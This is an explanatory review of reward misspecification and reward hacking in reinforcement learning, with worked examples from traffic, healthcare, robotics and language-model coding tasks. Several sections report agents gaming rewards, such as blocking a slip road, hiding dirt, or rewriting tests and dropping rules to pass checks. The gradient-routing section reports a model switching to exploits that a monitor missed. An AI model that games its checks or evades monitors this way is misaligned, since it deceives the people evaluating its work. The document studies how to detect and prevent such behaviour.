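If designers know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop training before the true reward starts to fall. They stop once the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the courier example, the gain is 1.41 before the wall and 0.45 along it. The limit for 45 degrees is 1, so the courier would stop at two deliveries of each kind, for a true reward of 2. If the designers wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the limit would be 0.37, and the courier would continue to the worst outcome.

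With the right angle, early stopping prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the permitted angle, so it often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising. Other fixes change the training itself. For example, the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of plausible proxy rewards that correlate well enough with the true reward.

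### What happens as agents become more capable

A year before Karwowski and colleagues, Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit bad rewards more. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. For each of nine misspecified rewards, they trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then compared the proxy reward with the true reward.

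| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
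| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | – |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other cars, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the others drive at 25, the average is 22.5, even though the waiting car never reaches its destination.

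The change from merging to blocking came abruptly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions and found them in four of the nine cases. They concluded that a steady trend in smaller models does not reliably predict what a larger one will do. Agents with finer control over their cars' acceleration also did worse on the true traffic reward, without doing better on the proxy. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight.

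Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it was negative only in the traffic case that used average speed. In the other hacked cases, the two rewards remained positively correlated, though less strongly after training than before.

Two of the five failures also depend on whose preferences define the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Many patients would gladly pay the difference.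 The COVID-19 agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but its true reward fell because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. Both failures are conflicts between objectives as much as errors of measurement. The blocked slip road is better evidence of hacking, because it is hard to think of anyone who would want it.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew. Later work on language models only partly supports this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found that hacking in a coding task appeared only in models above a certain size. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, found a smaller gap between the two in stronger models. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed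 many more of the hidden tests. Some of the weaker models' gap may reflect a lack of skill rather than hacking, but even the strongest models had a gap.

The two sets of results are compatible, because greater ability helps a model both to find loopholes and to do the task properly. Pan and colleagues' larger traffic-control models earned more proxy reward by blocking the slip road than they could have by letting cars merge. A strong coding agent, by contrast, can often pass the visible tests by writing a program that works. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward hacking in today's large models rarely appears as complete failure at the task. More often, the model learns to produce work that looks good to the person or system evaluating it.

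## Testing for a misspecified reward and limiting the damage

A rising reward shows that an agent is getting better at earning reward, but not that it is getting better at its task. Designers need evidence from outside the reward to judge how well the agent performs the task. The checks on preference order and risk tolerance described earlier can reveal some faults before training, but others appear only once an agent has searched for ways to raise its return.

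### Five checks

A designer can work through these checks in order:

1. Log outcomes that are not in the reward, such as a courier's near misses and the complaints it causes.
2. Compare these outcomes with the reward throughout training, and look for periods when the reward rises while the outcomes get worse.
3. Watch the agent at work, starting with the runs that earned the most reward.
4. Change the weights one at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
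5. Write some exploits by hand and calculate how much reward they would earn.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated the experiment in which agents blocked a slip road to raise average speed. Their agent did well on average speed, but total commuting time was about 25 times as long as under a policy that imitates human drivers. Logging commuting times would have exposed the problem. If the reward and the outcomes both get worse, the more likely cause is a failure in training.

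One check at the end of training is not enough. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* that reward hacking developed gradually in 67% of cases, appeared suddenly in 24%, and came and went in 9%. In healthcare, where trying out a bad policy could harm patients, designers have to estimate outcomes from past records.

Changing the weights shows which parts of the reward the designer has tested. Suppose the courier's reward includes a penalty for wet floors, but the simulated hospital has no wet floors. Doubling or removing the penalty doesn't change the courier's behaviour, so good results in the simulator are no evidence that the penalty is right. The designer should add wet floors to the simulator to test the penalty.

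Designers can test a reward before training an agent by writing an exploit by hand and checking how it scores. Before training the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug, Osei wrote two simple policies and ran each on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, and the other carried the dirt to the bin. Their average sensor readings were 24.0 and 23.9 out of 24, although the first delivered nothing to the bin and the second delivered an average of 3.6 of the four patches. The readings did not distinguish hiding dirt from removing it. For a walking robot, the hand-written exploit could be as simple as standing still.

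### Poor training or a bad reward?

An agent that does something undesirable may have a bad reward, or it may have learned badly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates these explanations with a small example. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits are each four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step before the last, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The reward for falling into a pit is normally −10, but Jueng changed it to 5 in one experiment and 20 in another. In both experiments, the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs.

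On a grid this small, a computer can find the best policy exactly by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state until the values stop changing. The results are easy to check by hand. Going to the goal takes seven steps that cost 0.1 and an eighth that earns 10:

goal: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 6.38

Going to a pit that pays R takes three steps that cost 0.1 and a fourth that earns R:

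pit: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + R × 0.95³ ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

These returns are equal when R is about 7.774, so the pit is the best choice only if it pays more than that.

| Pit reward | Return from pit | Return from goal | Best policy | Learned policy | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit | Training |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit | Reward |

When the pit gave a reward of 5, the agent kept falling into it before it could discover the goal. Jueng admits to having first mistaken this for reward hacking, but the remedy is better exploration. When the pit gave a reward of 20, the agent had learned exactly the behaviour that the function rewarded, and more training would not have helped.

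A reward of 5 for falling into a pit is still too high, because an agent that takes 16 steps to reach the goal gets a return of about 3.6, less than the 4.00 for falling into the pit. The best policy under this reward is the intended one, but the reward ranks some mediocre policies wrongly, and training often ends with a mediocre policy.

Most real tasks are too large for value iteration. A designer can instead write a policy that does the task properly and calculate its return under the same reward. If this policy earns more than the trained agent, the training has fallen short. If the agent earns more by doing something nobody wants, the reward is misspecified. In the pit example, a script that walks to the goal earns 6.38, compared with the agent's 4.00 in one case and 16.86 in the other. The comparison correctly identifies a training problem in the first case and a reward problem in the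 second.

### Stress tests

Shihab and colleagues' stress test changes something that should not affect a score and measures whether the score changes. For example, a tester might reformat a language model's answer without altering its content, or slightly change the physics of a robot simulator. A large drop suggests that the score depended on the formatting or on a bug in the simulator. The method includes a check that each change left the meaning intact.

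Shihab and colleagues compared the results with human judgements. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking cases that the test flagged.

| Cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| 1,200 language model cases | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Experts judged that 21.3% of the reinforcement learning episodes, or about 460, involved hacking. At these rates, the test would find about 375 of them, miss about 85 and raise about 100 false alarms. The test would be less useful where hacking is rare. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking and the test's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in eight would be real.

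An earlier version of the paper reports the same precision and recall for a combination of six detectors on the same number of episodes, so it is unclear how much the stress test contributes.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

No set of tests covers every situation an agent will meet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore have the agent treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

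P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The constant β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If the training environment had no wet floors, a true reward that penalises them heavily fits the evidence as well as one that ignores them.

The agent plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose the courier can take a four-step route across a wet floor or a six-step dry route, and each step has a reward of −1. If the plausible rewards for crossing the wet floor are 5, 0 and −5, the worst total is −9 for the wet route and −6 for the dry one. The courier therefore takes the dry route, even though its written reward has no term for wet floors.

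Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grids where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but the agent later encountered lava. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava. Agents using inverse reward design reliably avoided it when they had a direct indicator of each terrain type. They did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

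The method makes an agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including things that would help. For example, a courier might not use a new automatic door. The method also has to solve planning problems while working out the likely rewards, which is slow in complex environments, and it can fail if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a hospital already has a courier that works reasonably well, it can limit how far a new one departs from that courier's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues assume, as in their definition of reward hacking, that the proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward under a trusted policy, here the existing courier's. This correlation can break down in unfamiliar situations, so they penalise the agent for behaviour that would be unusual under that policy.

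They measure the difference between the policies by the chi-squared divergence, χ². They divide the new policy's frequency of each combination of situation and action by the trusted policy's, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. If the trusted courier spends 80% of its time in main corridors and 20% in side corridors, a new courier spends 60% in main corridors and 40% in side corridors, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 0.25. A courier that spent half its time on something the trusted one did 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 24.

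Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy. With an r of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. If the divergence were 1, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the new courier might be worse than the old one. The theorem does not cover a policy that does things the trusted one never does.

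Language-model training commonly uses a similar penalty, but that penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. For example, giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time can lead to very different blood sugar levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the policies reach as well as their actions.

They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a language model, and a small grid where a robot earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered. In the diabetes simulation they reversed the roles, making health the true reward and the cost of insulin part of the proxy. This is a clearer example of hacking, since few people would endanger a patient to save money on insulin.

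| True reward (higher is better) | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, the penalty turned a large loss into a gain. In the COVID-19 simulation, the gain was only about 11% of what training on the true reward achieved, perhaps because much better policies were too different from the trusted one. The results use the best penalty strength for each task. This strength would be harder to choose for a designer who cannot measure the true reward, and the value suggested by the theorem depends on the unknown correlation r.

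### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the influence of rewards that seem unreliable. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and several annotators rate its reward. The agent then scores each action as follows:

score = average value / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m is the standard deviation of the agent's estimates and σ_h is that of the annotators' ratings. The constants λ, α and β set how strongly each kind of disagreement counts. If λ is 5 and α and β are both 0.5, an action with a value of 8 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 scores 8/11, or about 0.73. A safer action with a value of 6 and both standard deviations at 0.2 scores 3, so the agent prefers it.

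On a grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the final 100 episodes. However, Singha simulated the annotators and programmed them to disagree about the traps. If people all make the same mistake about a reward, the agent can't detect it from their ratings. In a separate comparison, discounting based on the agent's own estimates alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and adding the annotators brought the number close to zero.

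Avoiding traps did not make the agent good at its task, since its true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The formula also works badly for negative values. With the same uncertainty as the tempting action above, an action worth −10 scores −0.91, so the agent would prefer it to an action with a certain value of −3.

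### Penalising known exploits

Once designers have found an exploit, they can penalise it. Osei's cleaning robot could raise its sensor reading without delivering dirt, either by covering the dirt or by still carrying it when the run ended. Osei subtracted 2 from the reward each time it did either. After training, the robot no longer covered dirt and delivered two of the four patches, compared with none before. It still picked up one patch without delivering it, although the paper describes this behaviour as eliminated.

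The penalty suits this environment unusually well. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot, so:

rise in sensor reading = deliveries + penalised acts

Subtracting 1 for each penalised act would therefore make the proxy equal to the true reward, but few designers will know every exploit this precisely. A strict limit on penalised acts would also guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any sensor reading, but Osei did not test this.

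The experiment does not show what the penalty would achieve alone, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, performance fell back towards its original level after new experience overwrote the demonstrations.

### When a penalty teaches evasion

Penalising the exploits that a monitor detects can teach an agent to use others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to combine given numbers into a target number. The model returned a program containing its answer and a test of that answer, and earned full reward if the answer passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

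When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. In a simpler experiment, a model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When detected words were penalised, the model consistently used "indeed".

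Gradient routing uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from each response, without changing the reward:

1. Add two new groups of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. If the monitor flags a response as cheating, update only the group that will be deleted.
3. Otherwise, update both groups.
4. After training, delete the second group.

The researchers also trained the first group alone on separate coding problems where cheating was impossible. Before the deletion, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of its responses. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and on problems where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing mattered, because deleting one group without having used the monitor to route the updates left a cheating rate of about 22%.

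Undetected cheating may have stayed rare because the model could already earn full reward by replacing tests and had little to gain from other methods. This would not explain every result, since some smaller models tried undetected exploits throughout training and still cheated much less after the deletion.

A model trained with gradient routing often does worse at its intended task than one trained with a penalty, partly because some useful skills may end up in the deleted neurons. If the model learns only to cheat during training, there is no good behaviour to keep. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used single-response tasks and simple monitors with known blind spots.

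Penalties also affect which outcomes to log. Once a hospital penalises near misses, it can no longer treat a low count as independent evidence of safety, because the courier may have learned to avoid the sensor. The hospital should keep some measures, such as patients' complaints, out of the reward.

### Combining rewards from several designers

Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley suggest another safeguard in *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a proposal on the research funding site Manifund. Several people would each independently write a reward for the same task. The agent would treat these rewards as separate objectives and combine them by a rule such as max-min, the average or the median. The idea comes from software engineering, where NASA had separate teams write the same program so that comparing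 the results would reveal errors.

Suppose three designers each write a reward function. A courier that races past patients gets returns of 9, 8 and 2, while a careful courier gets 6 from each. The average slightly favours the racing courier (6.3 against 6), but max-min compares the lowest returns (2 against 6) and chooses the careful one. The 2 comes from the only designer who remembered to penalise close passes. Max-min is just as sensitive to a designer who penalises something harmless by mistake. It also requires the designers to use comparable scales.

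The benefit depends on the designers making different mistakes. If each of three designers has a 20% chance of forgetting close passes, independently of the others, all three will forget only 0.8% of the time. If they forget for the same reason, such as a task description that never mentions patients, the chance could be as high as 20%.

The Manifund proposal reports no results. It lists strongly correlated errors as a risk but describes them as very unlikely, citing Booth and colleagues' study of trial-and-error reward design. But that study also contains evidence of shared mistakes, since most participants misunderstood rewards in the same way and many of their rewards failed in the same layouts.

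Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards gives a stronger reason for doubt. All nine of the rewards they tested for risk ranked reckless driving above staying parked, although they came from different publications and covered different driving tasks. If every designer's reward has this flaw, combining the rewards by max-min, average or median will not remove it.

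## Robots: rewards with many terms

A walking robot has to go where it is told without falling, wasting energy or damaging itself. Designers usually train it in simulation on a weighted sum of terms for these aims. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), rewards for humanoid robots often have 20 or more terms. Each term needs a weight, so designers can get the balance wrong in many ways.

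### A reward for a four-legged robot

*CARO* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots, calculates the reward at every step as a weighted sum of 14 terms.

| Quantity | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded velocity, from 0 to 1 | 1 | Go where told |
| Match to commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Turn when told |
| Time a foot spent in the air minus 0.5 seconds, counted when it lands | 1 | Prevent shuffling |
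| Vertical speed, squared | −2 | Prevent bouncing |
| Speed of rolling and pitching, squared | −0.05 | Prevent rocking |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 | Prevent leaning |
| Difference from a height of 0.36 metres, squared | −1 | Prevent crouching |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | Save energy and spare the motors |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | Prevent jerks |
| Change in commands to the joints since the last step, squared | −0.01 | Prevent shaking |
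| Number of collisions | −1 | Prevent knocks |
| Distance past the joints' limits | −10 | Prevent damage to joints |
| Distance of joints from their default pose | −0.05 | Prevent odd postures at rest |
| Speed of feet touching the ground | −0.05 | Prevent slipping |

Only the first two terms describe the task. The penalties for collisions and joint positions express limits, and the term for time in the air is a hint, because long steps are useful only if they help the robot walk.

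The velocity term is e^(−error²/σ), where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ is 0.25, a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second receives 1 for walking at that speed, 0.85 for walking at 0.8 metres per second and 0.02 for standing still. Exceeding the commanded speed also lowers the reward.

A motionless robot can still earn a fair amount of reward. If the command is to walk straight ahead, it matches the commanded turning rate perfectly, earning 0.5 for that and 0.52 per step in total, with almost no penalties. Perfect walking earns 1.5 per step before the other terms. If those terms subtract more than 0.98 per step on average, standing still is the better policy. The term for time in the air can add to this loss, since a foot that lands after 0.3 seconds lowers the reward by 0.2.

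The smallest weights do not always produce the smallest penalties. Suppose each of a robot's 12 joints applies a torque of 10 newton-metres and accelerates at 200 radians per second squared. The penalties are:

- torque: 12 × 10² × 0.00001 = 0.012
- acceleration: 12 × 200² × 0.00000025 = 0.12

The acceleration penalty is ten times larger, although its weight is 40 times smaller.

Suitable weights also vary with the robot and the task. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses separately tuned weights for different models of four-legged robot. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which tested its controller on a real robot, also uses 14 terms, but its largest weight, 10, goes to a term for coordinating the legs, while following the commanded speed has a weight of only 5. A designer who read these weights as priorities would conclude that leg coordination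 matters more than following the commanded speed.

### What happens without a term

*Acrobotics* (2025) tested what some of these terms contribute by removing them one at a time from the reward for a four-legged robot on an obstacle course. The penalties on torque and on changes in commands both seemed critical. Removing the penalty on joint acceleration made no significant difference, which the paper attributes to its very small weight. This explanation may not be right, since the size of a penalty also depends on its units, as in the calculation above.

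Small changes to a smoothness term can also affect whether training succeeds. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises changes in how fast commands change, instead of the changes themselves. Commands of 0, 1, 2, 3 and commands of 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at every step, so the usual penalty is the same for both. The new one penalises only the second sequence, which would make the robot shake. When the researchers went back to the earlier setting, two of three training runs collapsed.

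Other terms protect the robot's body. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), a humanoid trained without the reward for foot height or the reward for preventing stumbles took faster steps, but its feet hit the ground with dangerous force. In *PGTT* (2025), removing a reward for the timing of foot movements cut success on stairs from 83.4% to 75.5%, while removing a penalty on foot contact cut it only to 82.6%. *Gait in Eight* (2025) trained a four-legged robot directly on the hardware, where every fall risks damage. Adding penalties to the reward for following commands halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed.

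*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* found that a small set of reward terms was enough for two humanoid models to walk on rough ground, so not every robot needs a long list. Training varied the simulated physics and pushed the robots at random. A robot with a poor gait probably falls more often under these conditions, which discourages some behaviour that would otherwise need its own penalty.

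### Limits instead of penalties

A robot can learn to incur a penalty if other reward terms outweigh it. Designers who want a firmer limit can use a constrained MDP, end the run when the robot breaks the limit, or make the unwanted action impossible.

Ending a run works as a penalty because the robot loses all its later rewards, which can total up to 150 with a reward of 1.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) combines this approach with penalties for behaviour that tends to end runs, so the robot is also penalised before it fails. If a joint turns faster than 50 radians per second, the run stops too, but the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to earn. This keeps the simulation stable without counting the event as a failure, so this kind of stop gives the robot little reason to avoid high joint speeds.

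Rules for ending runs can also define the task in ways that designers overlook. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), includes one from researchers who wanted a simulated humanoid to discover many different gaits. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that zero was impossible. When they removed a rule that ended a run if the robot's torso dropped too low, the robot immediately fell over and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The search for variety had worked, but the height rule had supplied much of the researchers' definition of walking.

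A second account, from a public interview, describes the same problem on real hardware, though in a fusion reactor rather than a robot. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma in place with magnetic coils. It succeeded partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists who ran the reactor asked the researchers not to use this strategy again, so they removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully. Removing the coils avoided the need to measure the strain and choose a suitable weight for penalising it.

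Limits are harder to use when nobody knows the right level. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, point out that a designer can rarely tell in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need. A limit set too low prevents the robot from doing its job, and one set too high has no effect.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Abdolmaleki and colleagues proposed a method called MO-MPO, which lets designers set priorities without knowing the scale of each reward. Each update has three steps:

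1. For each objective, estimate the return that follows from each action.
2. For each objective, make its better actions more likely, but let the policy change by no more than a limit, ε, set for that objective.
3. Fit one new policy to the average of the results.

The value ε limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a robot chooses between a fast movement and an efficient one with equal probability. An ε of 0.1 for speed lets the speed objective raise the probability of the fast movement to at most 72%. An ε of 0.02 for energy lets the energy objective raise the probability of the efficient movement to at most 60%, leaving 40% for the fast one. The new policy averages 72% and 40%, so it chooses the fast movement 56% of the time.

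Measuring energy in joules instead of kilowatt-hours would multiply the energy returns by 3.6 million but not change this result, because ε limits how much the behaviour can change, whatever the size of the rewards. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real robots and report that it outperformed weighted sums on several complex tasks. The method still needs a separate training run for each trade-off.

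*SSR* (2026) divides the reward for a humanoid into three groups, for general movement, safe footholds and style. It learns to predict the return from each group separately, then weights the groups 1, 0.25 and 0.2 when it updates the policy. The designer has fewer trade-offs to set between groups, but each group is still a weighted sum, with just as many terms to tune.

In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) found that learning about other trade-offs can help even when the designer cares about only one. Like the networks described earlier, theirs takes the reward weights as an input, but it is trained on experience collected using only the original weights. About half of the updates use these weights, and the rest multiply them by random factors between 0.25 and 4.

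On 23 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on the original reward by around 10%. Exploring with varied weights as well made the agent easier to adjust after training but worse at the original task. Because the tasks were simulated, the results don't show whether an engineer could safely adjust a real robot this way.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error in reward design. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains, most systems follow the same loop:

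1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
2. Software checks that the programs run.
3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
4. The system scores the policies.
5. The language model sees the results and revises the best reward, and the loop begins again.

Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2024, made this approach popular. It keeps the reward whose policy has the best task score and shows the language model how the value of each term changed during training. In one round on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

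Later systems changed parts of the loop. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards and combines promising candidates. In RDA, a model that can interpret images judges frames from a video of the robot, so the system needs no task score. DrEureka prompts the language model for safe, smooth movement, has it choose how to vary the simulated physics, and compares the resulting policies on a real robot.

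Each team tested its system differently, so it was hard to tell which changes helped. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore introduced a common benchmark, BIRD, in October 2026. It compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained far fewer. REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

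The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most from its own reward during training;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- showing the language model the previous four turns of its work.

Advice on reward design, the simulator's source code and more elaborate search methods showed no clear benefit, though many of the effects were too uncertain to rule one out. The researchers then made a few simple changes to RDA. The new method and a version that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward took the top two places, including on tasks not used to develop them.

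Further rounds of revision helped less and less. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The rewards did not generally become more like the benchmark's hand-written ones as the policies trained on them improved. This supports Booth and colleagues' advice to keep the reward that helps an agent learn separate from the measure of success. It also means the result depends heavily on that measure.

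### High scores for strange behaviour

BIRD checked whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour by comparing them with human ratings. Two of its researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Their completion ratings correlated well with the scores on simple tabletop tasks (0.78), but much less on tasks that involved assisting a patient (0.36) and on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid had to walk or crawl (0.26).

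Of 67 policies trained on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed their limbs. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well. These two used no language model or training, so the loophole must lie in the reference reward.

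On another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but once pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would be enough to cause severe pain. This behaviour would be unacceptable in a care robot, whereas an odd gait may not matter in an empty warehouse.

There were only two raters, both among the paper's authors, who knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Their verdict was much clearer on HumanoidBench, where 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The problem was less common elsewhere. Across all the tasks with naturalness ratings, 11 of the 75 clips (15%) that scored high for completion scored low for naturalness.

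Replacing the task score with a judge that watches videos would not necessarily help, because a video may not show force or speed accurately. On the best policies, the image model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice as much as the human ratings did. An agent can also learn to exploit what the judge cannot see. Dharna and colleagues recount an OpenAI experiment from 2017 in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

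In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewards generated by two systems, Eureka and URDP, failed on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands.

| | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Agent earned a high reward but failed the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Reward gave no useful signal, and the agent learned almost nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |

Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards therefore had one of these faults. In a task to open a pair of scissors, one reward included a term for how open they were, so the agent held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward. These figures show how much the system relies on its measure of success. If that measure is reliable, the search can discard faulty rewards, so the figures are not an estimate of how often the final robot would fail.

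To avoid these faults, Yang and colleagues trained policies with many different weights and estimated which terms affected success. A language model then used this information to write rewards for new tasks in a single round, leaving out terms that seemed irrelevant. The average success rate on six new tasks was 85%, but it fell to 9% when the language model had to guess from the task description which terms mattered. A term that sounds relevant can therefore be useless or harmful, and this is hard to detect by reading the reward.

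### From simulation to physical robots

If a simulated policy earns a high score by rocking in place, the reward is clearly wrong, and no real robot is needed to show it. But a simulation can't show that a reward is safe, because it may not model the harm that matters. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) reports that Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to feel for each step with its toe before climbing when it was trained without penalties for hitting its feet against the terrain. This behaviour worked in simulation but caused hardware failures.

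Testing on physical robots is slow and can break them, so researchers sometimes test only the reward. Yang and colleagues had people operate a real robot by remote control and recorded 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. The rewards their method generated scored the success higher in about 96% of the possible pairs of a success and a failure, compared with 54% for rewards that a language model wrote without their method and 50% for guessing.

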